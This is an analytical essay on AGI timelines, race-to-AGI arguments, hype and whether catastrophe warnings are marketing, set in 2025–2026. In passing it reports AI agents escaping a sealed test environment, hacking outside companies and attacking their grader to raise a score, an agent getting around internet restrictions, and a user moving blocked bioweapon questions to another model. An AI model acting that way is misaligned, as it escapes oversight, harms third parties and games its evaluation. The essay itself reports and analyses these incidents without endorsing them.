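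Whether to wait depends on how well early work keeps its value. Take the person who sets p at 0.05, and suppose a ten-year delay would halve the share of risk the research programme removes, from 0.2 to 0.1. The delay would then reduce the expected benefit by 0.00025 D, which is more than the programme costs. If the work would be just as effective ten years later, she should wait and save the money in the meantime. So people who expect AGI to be distant have good reason to put off research that depends on the details of future systems, but less reason to put off training researchers or building institutions, which takes a long time and remains useful if the technology changes.

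Gary Marcus has long combined doubts about AGI with support for regulation. Early in 2025, after Altman claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Marcus stood by his prediction that AGI would not arrive that year and compared Altman to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of a blood-testing company who went to prison for fraud. He had also signed the 2023 pause letter. These positions are consistent, because a system can be dangerous when people trust it with more than it can do.

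Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed the most influential alternative to the view that superintelligence is coming soon. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but remained under human control. It rejects both utopian and dystopian views that treat AI as something like a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, because many obstacles stand between a capable model and its economic effects. For example, businesses have to reorganise their work before they get much out of AI.

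Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology doesn't depend on LLMs being disappointing, because models can improve quickly while the world around them changes slowly. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), warns that readers who came round to the view because GPT-5 was a letdown may not have understood it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think that safety can wait. In the conversation with Mounk, Narayanan called existential threats and mass unemployment "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad that people were researching them. He and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient to accidents and attacks than restrict who may build powerful models, so a government that followed their advice would reject a pause but still have a lot of work to do.

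Their argument about obstacles is most persuasive for effects that need people's cooperation. A hospital, for example, can't use AI well until it has changed its procedures, trained its staff and satisfied its regulators. The argument is less persuasive for harms such as an AI agent breaking into a computer, which doesn't require any of those steps.

### Dangers that need no AGI

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the agents behind the break-in at Hugging Face had escaped a sealed test environment and had also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Hundreds of them coordinated, and METR's investigation showed that agents can learn to communicate and plan an attack together. Amodei adds that they attacked targets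 nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system grading them. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training.

None of this required AGI. The agents needed to be good at breaking into computers, and to have a way out and a goal that rewarded them for their score. The break-in would have happened even if they had been hopeless at law, nursing or office work. Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that act quickly on a purpose their designers haven't stated properly fits the case well.

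The incident is weaker evidence about AI agents in general, because OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and agents are more likely to hack during such a test than while booking flights. Martin's description of children who find new ways to follow instructions is partly right. But the owners of Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and it made little difference to them whether the agents that broke in were disobedient or too eager.

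Amodei's prediction that a future swarm could take over the internet depends on how fast agents improve. A reader can reject it and still accept that the July incident was a serious security failure. The Indian Express article similarly argues that rejecting a prediction "does not require rejecting the precaution". It proposes that regulators ask practical questions, such as whether outsiders can test a system, whether its owner can withdraw its access, and whether a person can actually stop it.

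These precautions change the calculation in the invented example, because a measure that prevents break-ins today has a benefit B that doesn't depend on AGI. The test becomes B + p × q × r × D > C. If B alone is larger than the cost C, the measure is worth taking even when p is zero, so the argument about timelines doesn't affect the decision. Secure test environments, mandatory incident reports and outside evaluators are plausible candidates, but a pause on training more powerful models is not, because it would leave the existing agents running.

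Deliberate misuse doesn't require AGI either. Gopal describes a September 2026 Anthropic report on 38 cases of misuse that the company had stopped, including cyberattacks, scams and surveillance. Five involved attempts to develop harmful biological agents faster. In one, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a user who wanted help making a virus spread more easily, and the user took the same questions to a competitor's model. No company can solve that problem alone, so even people who are sure that AGI will never come have a reason to support common safety rules.

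## How do companies and governments use claims about AGI's arrival to argue for speed or against rules?

People who think AGI is near often conclude that the world should slow down or prepare. Others who share this forecast want to build AGI faster because they expect a rival to build it first if they don't. Some opponents of regulation argue instead that AGI is far off or that its dangers are invented.

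### The race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which Field later tested on AI experts, contains the best-known version of the race argument. Aschenbrenner thought AGI was quite plausible by 2027, and that AI systems would then take over AI research and could soon produce superintelligence. He wrote that superintelligence would give its owner a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage", a line that Lindsay (2025) quotes with some scorn in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States and its allies had to reach superintelligence before China. He also argued for speed on safety grounds, because a country with a comfortable lead can slow down at the most dangerous stage, which it couldn't do if its rival were only a few weeks behind.

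In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. It wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The commission defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, and its recommendation gave no date.

The Manhattan Project is a less encouraging precedent than the commission intended. It began largely because scientists feared a German atomic bomb. Germany turned out to be nowhere near building one, which shows why an argument for racing needs evidence about what the rival is doing as well as a forecast about the technology. The Americans carried on after they discovered how far behind Germany was, so a large programme can continue after the reason for starting it has gone.

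The main objection to racing is that it produces the danger it is meant to prevent. Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, whose book on AI is discussed by Lindsay, expect states to rush for AGI and predict "a security dilemma of existential nature". In a security dilemma, each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel threatened and respond, which leaves both less safe.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of reaching AGI first if both race or both hold back. If only one races, its chance is 80%. The country that gets there first has a 20% chance of losing control of its AGI if it raced, because it skipped tests, and a 5% chance if it held back. The table gives the chance that the United States gets AGI first and keeps control of it.

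| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 47.5% | 19% |
| **US races** | 64% | 40% |

The United States and China each improve their own chance of success by racing, whatever the other does. But if both race, each has a 40% chance of success, compared with 47.5% if both hold back, and the chance that somebody loses control rises from 5% to 20%.

This example treats losing control as no worse than losing the race. Suppose instead that the American government scores an American AGI under control as 1, a Chinese one under control as 0, and a loss of control as −3. Holding back is then better than racing if China holds back (0.325 against 0.13), but racing is slightly better if China races (−0.20 against −0.32). Each country would hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. So people may disagree about racing because they disagree about how bad a loss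 of control would be, or about whether two rival governments could check each other's data centres.

Altman, whose company is in the race, supported coordination in September 2026. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that the companies would need their government's help with international agreements.

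People with similar forecasts of AGI's arrival can disagree about whether to race for it. Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI, and both published scenarios in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful around 2027. Aschenbrenner wants America to win the race. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, describes American officials who keep developing AI because they think they will otherwise "catastrophically lose to China". In the ending called "Race", this leads to human extinction.

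### Appeals to investors

Investors also care about how soon AGI will arrive. A venture capital fund, which buys stakes in young companies, usually has about ten years to return its clients' money, so AGI in 2070 is worth almost nothing to it. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, at the time the largest round for a private technology start-up. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), the explicit aim was to fund AGI research.

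The sums have since grown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion more in September 2026, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock-market listing described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. In the same document, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", so the pressure to raise money does not always lead companies to move faster.

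Lindsay, who studies military technology at Georgia Tech, points out that defence contractors and the officials who buy from them also gain from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory in the AI race. He calls this "securitization", where people exaggerate the threat of catastrophic war and neglect duller problems such as espionage. He puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, because he thinks AI systems can't make the commitments that human judgement requires. That argument has to be judged separately from the incentives he describes, which would exist whether or not AGI was close. Those incentives are a reason to ask for better evidence before funding a race.

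### Von der Leyen's "next year"

On 20 May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke about the EU's next long-term budget. When the current budget was negotiated, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but the Commission now expected this "already next year". Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* reproduces this passage, from which she concluded that the next budget "will need to respond fast".

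On 10 November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published a letter asking the European Commission President to withdraw her statement about AI. Its 73 signatories came from Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later, more than 200 people had signed. After a long process of requesting documents, the signatories had learned from the Commission that she relied on statements by Amodei, Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The letter called these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", as reprinted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). The signatories wanted her to retract the statement, examine companies' marketing claims properly and seek impartial scientific evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw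 AI comment*.

Their complaint about sources is convincing. The Commission relied on three people who run companies that sell AI or the chips for it. An official who tells the public what "we expect" should be able to name an independent source who expects the same. The Commission could have used AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which researchers' forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, although surveys can be wrong too, and "approaching human reasoning" is a much lower bar.

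The letter argues less convincingly that the claim was false. Its signatories fault the chief executives for lacking "empirical evidence and formal proof", but no forecast in either direction comes with formal proof. Von der Leyen's wording is also so vague that what happens by the end of 2026 can hardly refute it. Her defenders can cite Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, and her critics its results on office work.

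She used the forecast to argue for a modest policy, a flexible budget. A government that has no idea what AI will do by the 2030s has as much reason to want one as a government that expects human-level AI next year. The critics worry about broader effects. The civil liberties group told The National (2025) that relying on technology executives could undermine the Commission's ability to regulate their companies, and that "baseless AI hype" was feeding a speculative bubble. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) makes a similar charge about EU policy as a whole, though one speech about a budget isn't enough to establish it.

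Critics of such officials sometimes overstate their own evidence. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) bases its title on the 76% figure from the AAAI survey, but that figure concerns present methods, not when AGI will arrive.

### Sacks and the failed takeoff

David Sacks, then President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued in the other direction on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. "The Doomer narratives were wrong", he wrote in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints in full. He said they had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were specialising in different things. He also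 called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

Sacks was right that no company had run away with the lead, which is also a problem for Aschenbrenner, whose plan requires a lead long enough to allow time for safety work. But this is weak evidence about how close AGI is, since five companies can approach it at the same pace. August 2025 was also too early to declare the prediction of a rapid takeoff wrong, because its proponents expect the takeoff once AI can do most AI research, which *AI 2027* placed in 2027. Sacks partly conceded that it was too early, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

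His post supported competition among American companies and more open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He most feared an alliance of corporate and state power that would use "Trust & Safety" as a cover for censorship. The argument against central control doesn't depend on the claim that AGI is far away, and his later statements relied on that claim less and less. By January 2026 he was treating demands for stronger safety measures as a deliberate choice to abandon the race for AI dominance, according to Fortune (2026). That August he objected that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

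Sacks opposed strict rules both when he said AGI was overhyped and when he said America might lose the AI race. These positions are consistent if he thinks regulation does more harm than good at any speed of progress. But in that case, showing him that AGI is near wouldn't change his mind about rules, and might even strengthen his belief in the race.

### Trump's "hoax" and the accord

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, Trump wrote on social media that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax, and said that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the president meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10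 years", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

Johnson's version is a claim about dates that many people who worry about AI would accept. Trump's was much broader, and he offered no argument about what AI systems can do.

Trump also never claimed that powerful AI was far away. Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* reports that in the same posts he predicted AI and data centres would be the greatest engine of economic development in history, bigger than oil or the internet. His position is closest to Altman's old one, that powerful AI is coming soon and will be good, though Altman now wants government oversight. Trump's case against rules combines confidence in the technology with the race against China.

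Fifteen days later, on 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the four layers of control that the one-page text asks of every company training and deploying frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they are aligned, in areas such as computer security and biological threats, and that stop them from hacking systems in unintended ways
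- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the rest

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its text leaves open turning the steps into law "over time". Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu reports that Amodei called the pact only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. At the event, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

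The accord contradicts Trump's earlier position less than it appears to. Trump had dismissed an AI takeover, and the accord mostly concerns failures that had already happened, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. It also leaves out the part of Amodei's proposal that Trump most disliked, a limit on the pace of development. Arnold & Porter warns that a signatory that breaks its public promises could still face claims of deceptive practices, or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if it misled investors.

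On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, which is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. The administration, which had mocked fears of superintelligence, announced an "Era of Super Intelligence" without claiming that any machine had become more capable. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, describes the renaming as part of an attempt to repair AI's poor public image. In late November Trump said the SEC would make the term mandatory, though the commission had announced nothing.

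The government has used the new name for several bodies. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to keep America in the lead. The Justice Department's own task force will advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). By early December the companies had met government officials and promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors before the end of the year. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, adds that the independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027. Meeting or missing these deadlines will be an early sign of whether the accord has any practical effect.

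### The deep hype thesis

Belsunces Gonçalves thinks the vagueness of AGI promises explains much of this. Ordinary hype surrounds a particular product and fades when the product disappoints, but the deep hype around AGI can last much longer because its promises have no date.

These arguments start with promises that nobody can check yet, such as Demis Hassabis's hope that AGI will cure terrible diseases and help people "colonize the galaxy". Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, so listeners take him more seriously than they would a novelist. Belsunces Gonçalves calls such visions "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that people present with the authority of science, as if they were already on their way.

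Uncertainty then sustains the promises. He lists nine kinds, four of which concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will come and what it will be worth. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. If nobody agrees on what AGI is, nobody can use a disappointing model to show that AGI has failed to arrive. And if AGI could be used for almost anything, investors with different hopes can back the same company.

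The money comes from venture capitalists, who accept many failures in return for a few enormous successes. They therefore favour companies that promise to transform whole industries, and they encourage founders to overpromise. A large investment then makes the promise look more credible, which attracts more investment.

The final step is private control. If AGI is inevitable and could save or destroy humanity, the people building it seem to be its natural guardians, and public debate shrinks to how they should proceed. One of Belsunces Gonçalves's examples is Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers a way for people to prove their identity in a world full of AI. Altman would be selling both the technology and a remedy for one of the problems it causes.

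### What would count against it?

The thesis explains why AGI can attract money for years without a finished product, but the explanation is hard to disprove because it covers opposing views. Belsunces Gonçalves counts both promises of abundance and warnings of extinction as deep hype, and he treats people who ask for regulation and people who oppose it as parts of the same programme. He works from selected statements by prominent people and does not compare AGI with a technology whose promoters made modest promises. He also says that AGI is a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", though he earlier calls its feasibility controversial. If AGI turns out to be feasible, some of the claims he treats as fiction will have been forecasts of a real technology.

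He also says, incorrectly, that the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter six days after Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023. The letter came out in March, almost eight weeks before the hearing, so the hearing can't have set off the events as he describes.

A sharp fall in investment after a company missed a date for AGI would count against the thesis, since deep hype is supposed to survive disappointment. Evidence that investors are paying for today's products and not for the promise of AGI would also count against it. Investors' motives are hard to establish because the same companies offer both, but the companies' billions in revenue make this explanation more plausible than it was in 2023. The claim about private control would fail if governments took decisions about AI away from the companies.

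The events of September 2026 only partly support his claim about control. The accord does leave the companies to police themselves, but Amodei and Altman had asked for more government oversight, and the president refused. The government also did not always defer to the companies. The Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk, and officials had temporarily banned one of its models. If the companies were using AGI to keep the state at a distance, one would expect them to resist oversight and the president to push for it.

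The definition requires an undefined future, but AI leaders do name years, so dates are its most direct test. Belsunces Gonçalves collects several such forecasts, but most are harder to prove wrong than they look. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, so a later arrival wouldn't make him wrong. In 2024 Altman expected superintelligence in "a few thousand days", which could mean early 2030 (two thousand days) or 2038 (five thousand). Amodei wrote the same year that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or take much longer. These forecasts fit the thesis fairly well because, although each includes a number, almost nothing that happens in the next few years could refute it.

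Musk's forecast from early 2026 is different because he can miss its final deadline, which is the end of 2027 for AI smarter than any human. If he does and investors stay, Belsunces Gonçalves could claim some support but would first have to explain what happened at Tesla. Musk missed his 2020 deadline for a million robotaxis, a very definite promise, yet Tesla's share price rose several-fold that year. Investors may forgive a missed date because they trust the person who set it or because the company has other things to sell, and neither reason requires the promise to be vague.

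## Are warnings of catastrophe a form of marketing?

Some critics say that AI companies benefit commercially when their own people warn of catastrophe, which is a narrower accusation than the deep hype thesis. Some think the speakers don't believe what they say (the insincerity charge). Some accept that the fear is real but think the warnings advertise the product anyway (the advertising charge). Others suspect that companies stress the danger to get rules that would burden their competitors (the regulation charge). Evidence against one of these charges may not refute the other two.

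### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, Jacobin, 2026). Such critics accept a company's claim that its technology is extraordinarily powerful, but treat that power as harmful rather than beneficial. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the idea with Cory Doctorow's complaint about Meta, which tells investors that it is amazingly good at making people buy things. Critics who warn that Meta can control people's minds are repeating its pitch to investors, and if its advertising is only moderately effective, both the critics and the company are wrong.

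In 2021, Vinsel mainly criticized academics, journalists and film-makers for believing too much of what companies told them. With AI, many of the warnings come from the people who build the product, which adds marketing as a possible motive. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast with Vinsel, applies his idea to AI in this way. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a related argument in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. They see people who promise wonders and people who predict doom as alike, because both assume that AI is immensely powerful.

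Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, puts the advertising charge most clearly. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies with enormous valuations need to be selling an enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. A buyer may conclude that it can also handle routine tasks such as answering emails. Serazio thinks the warnings have this effect even if nobody intends it, and he accepts that the risks may be real.

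### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish news report, says that he had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for caring more about safety. He announced his resignation in a thread on X, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces at length. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

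"This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote. He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He claimed that many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press to sound sensible, but admit to more fear in private. If that is true, the companies' public statements understate how worried their staff are, whereas insincere marketing would be expected to exaggerate it.

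He also explained why people who believe this keep building AI. He thought many at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not take by itself. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to limit their pace, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

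*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate given the competitive pressure, but did not call it fake. According to a Greek report, Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, Coxon considered Anthropic's efforts sincere but thought no company could responsibly develop AI that surpasses humans unless governments intervened or all the companies slowed down. He said he was leaving the industry.

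Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Stanciuc describes Hubinger's post as unprompted, while Seymour calls it "officially sanctioned, even approved". If Anthropic did approve it, the company let a senior employee say publicly that it lacked a solution to the problem it is best known for working on. Such an admission would be unusual in an advertisement, though it might impress people who value candour.

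### The reactions

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers, told the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". The presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Philip Ball, who recounts the exchange in Prospect, was dismayed that so few journalists asked where such claims come from, and that they assumed the people who make the technology know best. He also found it odd that a junior researcher had caused the alarm, when Nick Bostrom had made much the same case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

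Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* was much more hostile. It suggested cynical marketing and the pleasure of feeling important as likely motives, though it accepted that the speakers might believe what they said. It mainly objected that insiders who predict doom usually keep working on AI. It argued that they want the public to accept AI as inevitable and to discuss only how to build it, not whether to. This criticism fits many people in the industry but not Coxon, who had just resigned and suggested a temporary ban.

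The news site Zeteo published two opposing essays. Nate Soares argued that the threat was real, and the next day the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx advised readers to treat the industry's warnings with caution, because the industry is not the most trustworthy source on where its technology is heading. Marx's point about trust is reasonable, and companies' optimistic forecasts deserve the same caution.

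Seymour's reply in Jacobin is more careful than its headline. He doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but he thinks their fear serves to justify building the technology, on the grounds that less conscientious people will build it first if conscientious people hold back. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of his article, points out that companies therefore present AI both as a threat to human existence and as something they must develop as fast as possible. This matches Coxon's own account of Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, because people racing towards a real danger would reason the same way.

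Seymour therefore also attacks the prediction itself. He argues that an LLM is a fixed mathematical function with no inner life or purposes of its own. Researchers may say it has a "goal" because this helps them predict its behaviour, but he argues that the goal is only a pattern observers have noticed. In his view, warnings of extinction depend on treating that pattern as a real cause that can produce new goals, such as avoiding being switched off or gathering resources.

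The argument about extinction doesn't require AI systems to have an inner life, though, only to act as if they were pursuing a goal and find intermediate steps towards it. OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face. Seymour answers that the agents only did what OpenAI had set them up to do by connecting them to tools and loosening their restrictions, though nobody had asked them to attack that company. He is more persuasive about the gap between that incident and human extinction, since an agent that hacks a website to improve its score has not shown that it would resist control in general or could overpower people trying to stop it.

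### GPT-2 and Mythos

Companies have also used warnings to explain why they were withholding a product. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam on a large scale. Some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. In August two graduate students built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing, and in November OpenAI released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

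On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company gave access to around 40 organisations, including the 12 members of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "fear-based marketing". TechCrunch's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too* reports that he soon confirmed that OpenAI's competing tool, GPT-5.5 Cyber, would also go only to selected users, who had to submit their credentials and planned use.

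Altman's reversal is evidence that the restrictions on Mythos were more than a publicity stunt. As the head of a rival company, he had a strong reason to expose a bluff, and he could have done so by releasing an equally capable tool to everybody. But he may have decided that restricting access was good for OpenAI's image. A limited release can make a product more desirable, as with luxury goods, so the loss of sales alone doesn't prove that a company is worried.

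When OpenAI warned about GPT-2 in February 2019, it was a non-profit organisation with no commercial product, although it needed a great deal of money for research. Anthropic had large sales and plans for a stock-market listing when it warned about Mythos, so on motive alone its warning would deserve more suspicion. However, a government laboratory could test Anthropic's claim about what its model could do to a computer system, whereas nobody could test in advance OpenAI's prediction of how strangers would use convincing text.

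### What independent tests of Mythos found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test run by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates advanced AI. The first kind is capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded 73% of the time.

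The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to complete takeover. The institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. It failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems that came first.

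The institute acknowledged that testers had told Mythos to attack and given it access to the network, that the simulated company had no staff defending it, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result shows that Mythos could take over a small, weakly defended network, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed the company simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The institute had also cut its estimate of how long AI's hacking abilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos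 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend, though this may have been a one-time jump.

These results support Anthropic's warning but not all of the company's claims. Anthropic had expected to be six to eighteen months ahead of its competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but within a month GPT-5.5 was beating Mythos on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains part of the confusion. Mythos Preview had two versions, and some early comparisons used the weaker one, which was close to GPT-5.5.

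Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, the stronger version of Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, and Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was a major advance in exploiting flaws.

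The evidence is weaker for Anthropic's claim of a similar leap in finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But companies were also searching much harder than before, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

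Epoch AI concludes that the Mythos models' abilities "aren't just 'hype'". By the definition used earlier, the claim about exploiting flaws was not hype, but the claim of a leap in finding them went beyond the public evidence. The tests provide no evidence about extinction, but they show that one warning from Anthropic was largely accurate, which is a modest reason to take its other warnings seriously.

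### Comparing the charges with what companies do

Each charge leads to different expectations about conduct.

| Charge | One would expect | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Insiders who are calm in private and give up nothing | Insiders who give up jobs, sales or product releases |
| Advertising | Buyers and investors who find the product more attractive because of the warnings | Warnings that cost the companies customers, investment or permission to build |
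| Regulation | Demands for rules that cost competitors more than the company itself | Demands for rules that cost the leading companies most |

The charge that these warnings are insincere is weak. Coxon gave up his job, and other researchers had left OpenAI over similar fears. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on his blog that nobody was prepared for the consequences if machine intelligence kept rising rapidly. RMF24 reports that he asked for a coordinated slowdown and state intervention. He and Amodei had both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July.

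The companies have also accepted delays to their own work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI suspended further training and testing of its most capable models with tools, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits set for it.

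The pauses are good evidence that the companies take misbehaving agents seriously, since a company that was only pretending to worry would be unlikely to delay its next flagship model. They are weaker evidence that anyone there believes AI could cause human extinction. Most of the pauses followed actual break-ins and escapes, and a company may stop training because it fears lawsuits, regulators or another embarrassing incident. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra between two of the pauses.

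OpenAI and Anthropic plan to sell shares, which is evidence of a motive, because a reputation for building the most powerful technology in history would help them attract investors. The warning of existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence either way, because companies list everything that might go wrong in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Whether the warnings work as advertising depends on whether they attract more money than they drive away. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026) points out that companies like Anthropic regularly warn about AI and then take in tens of billions of dollars. This doesn't show that the warnings bring in the money, since customers also pay because the models write useful code.

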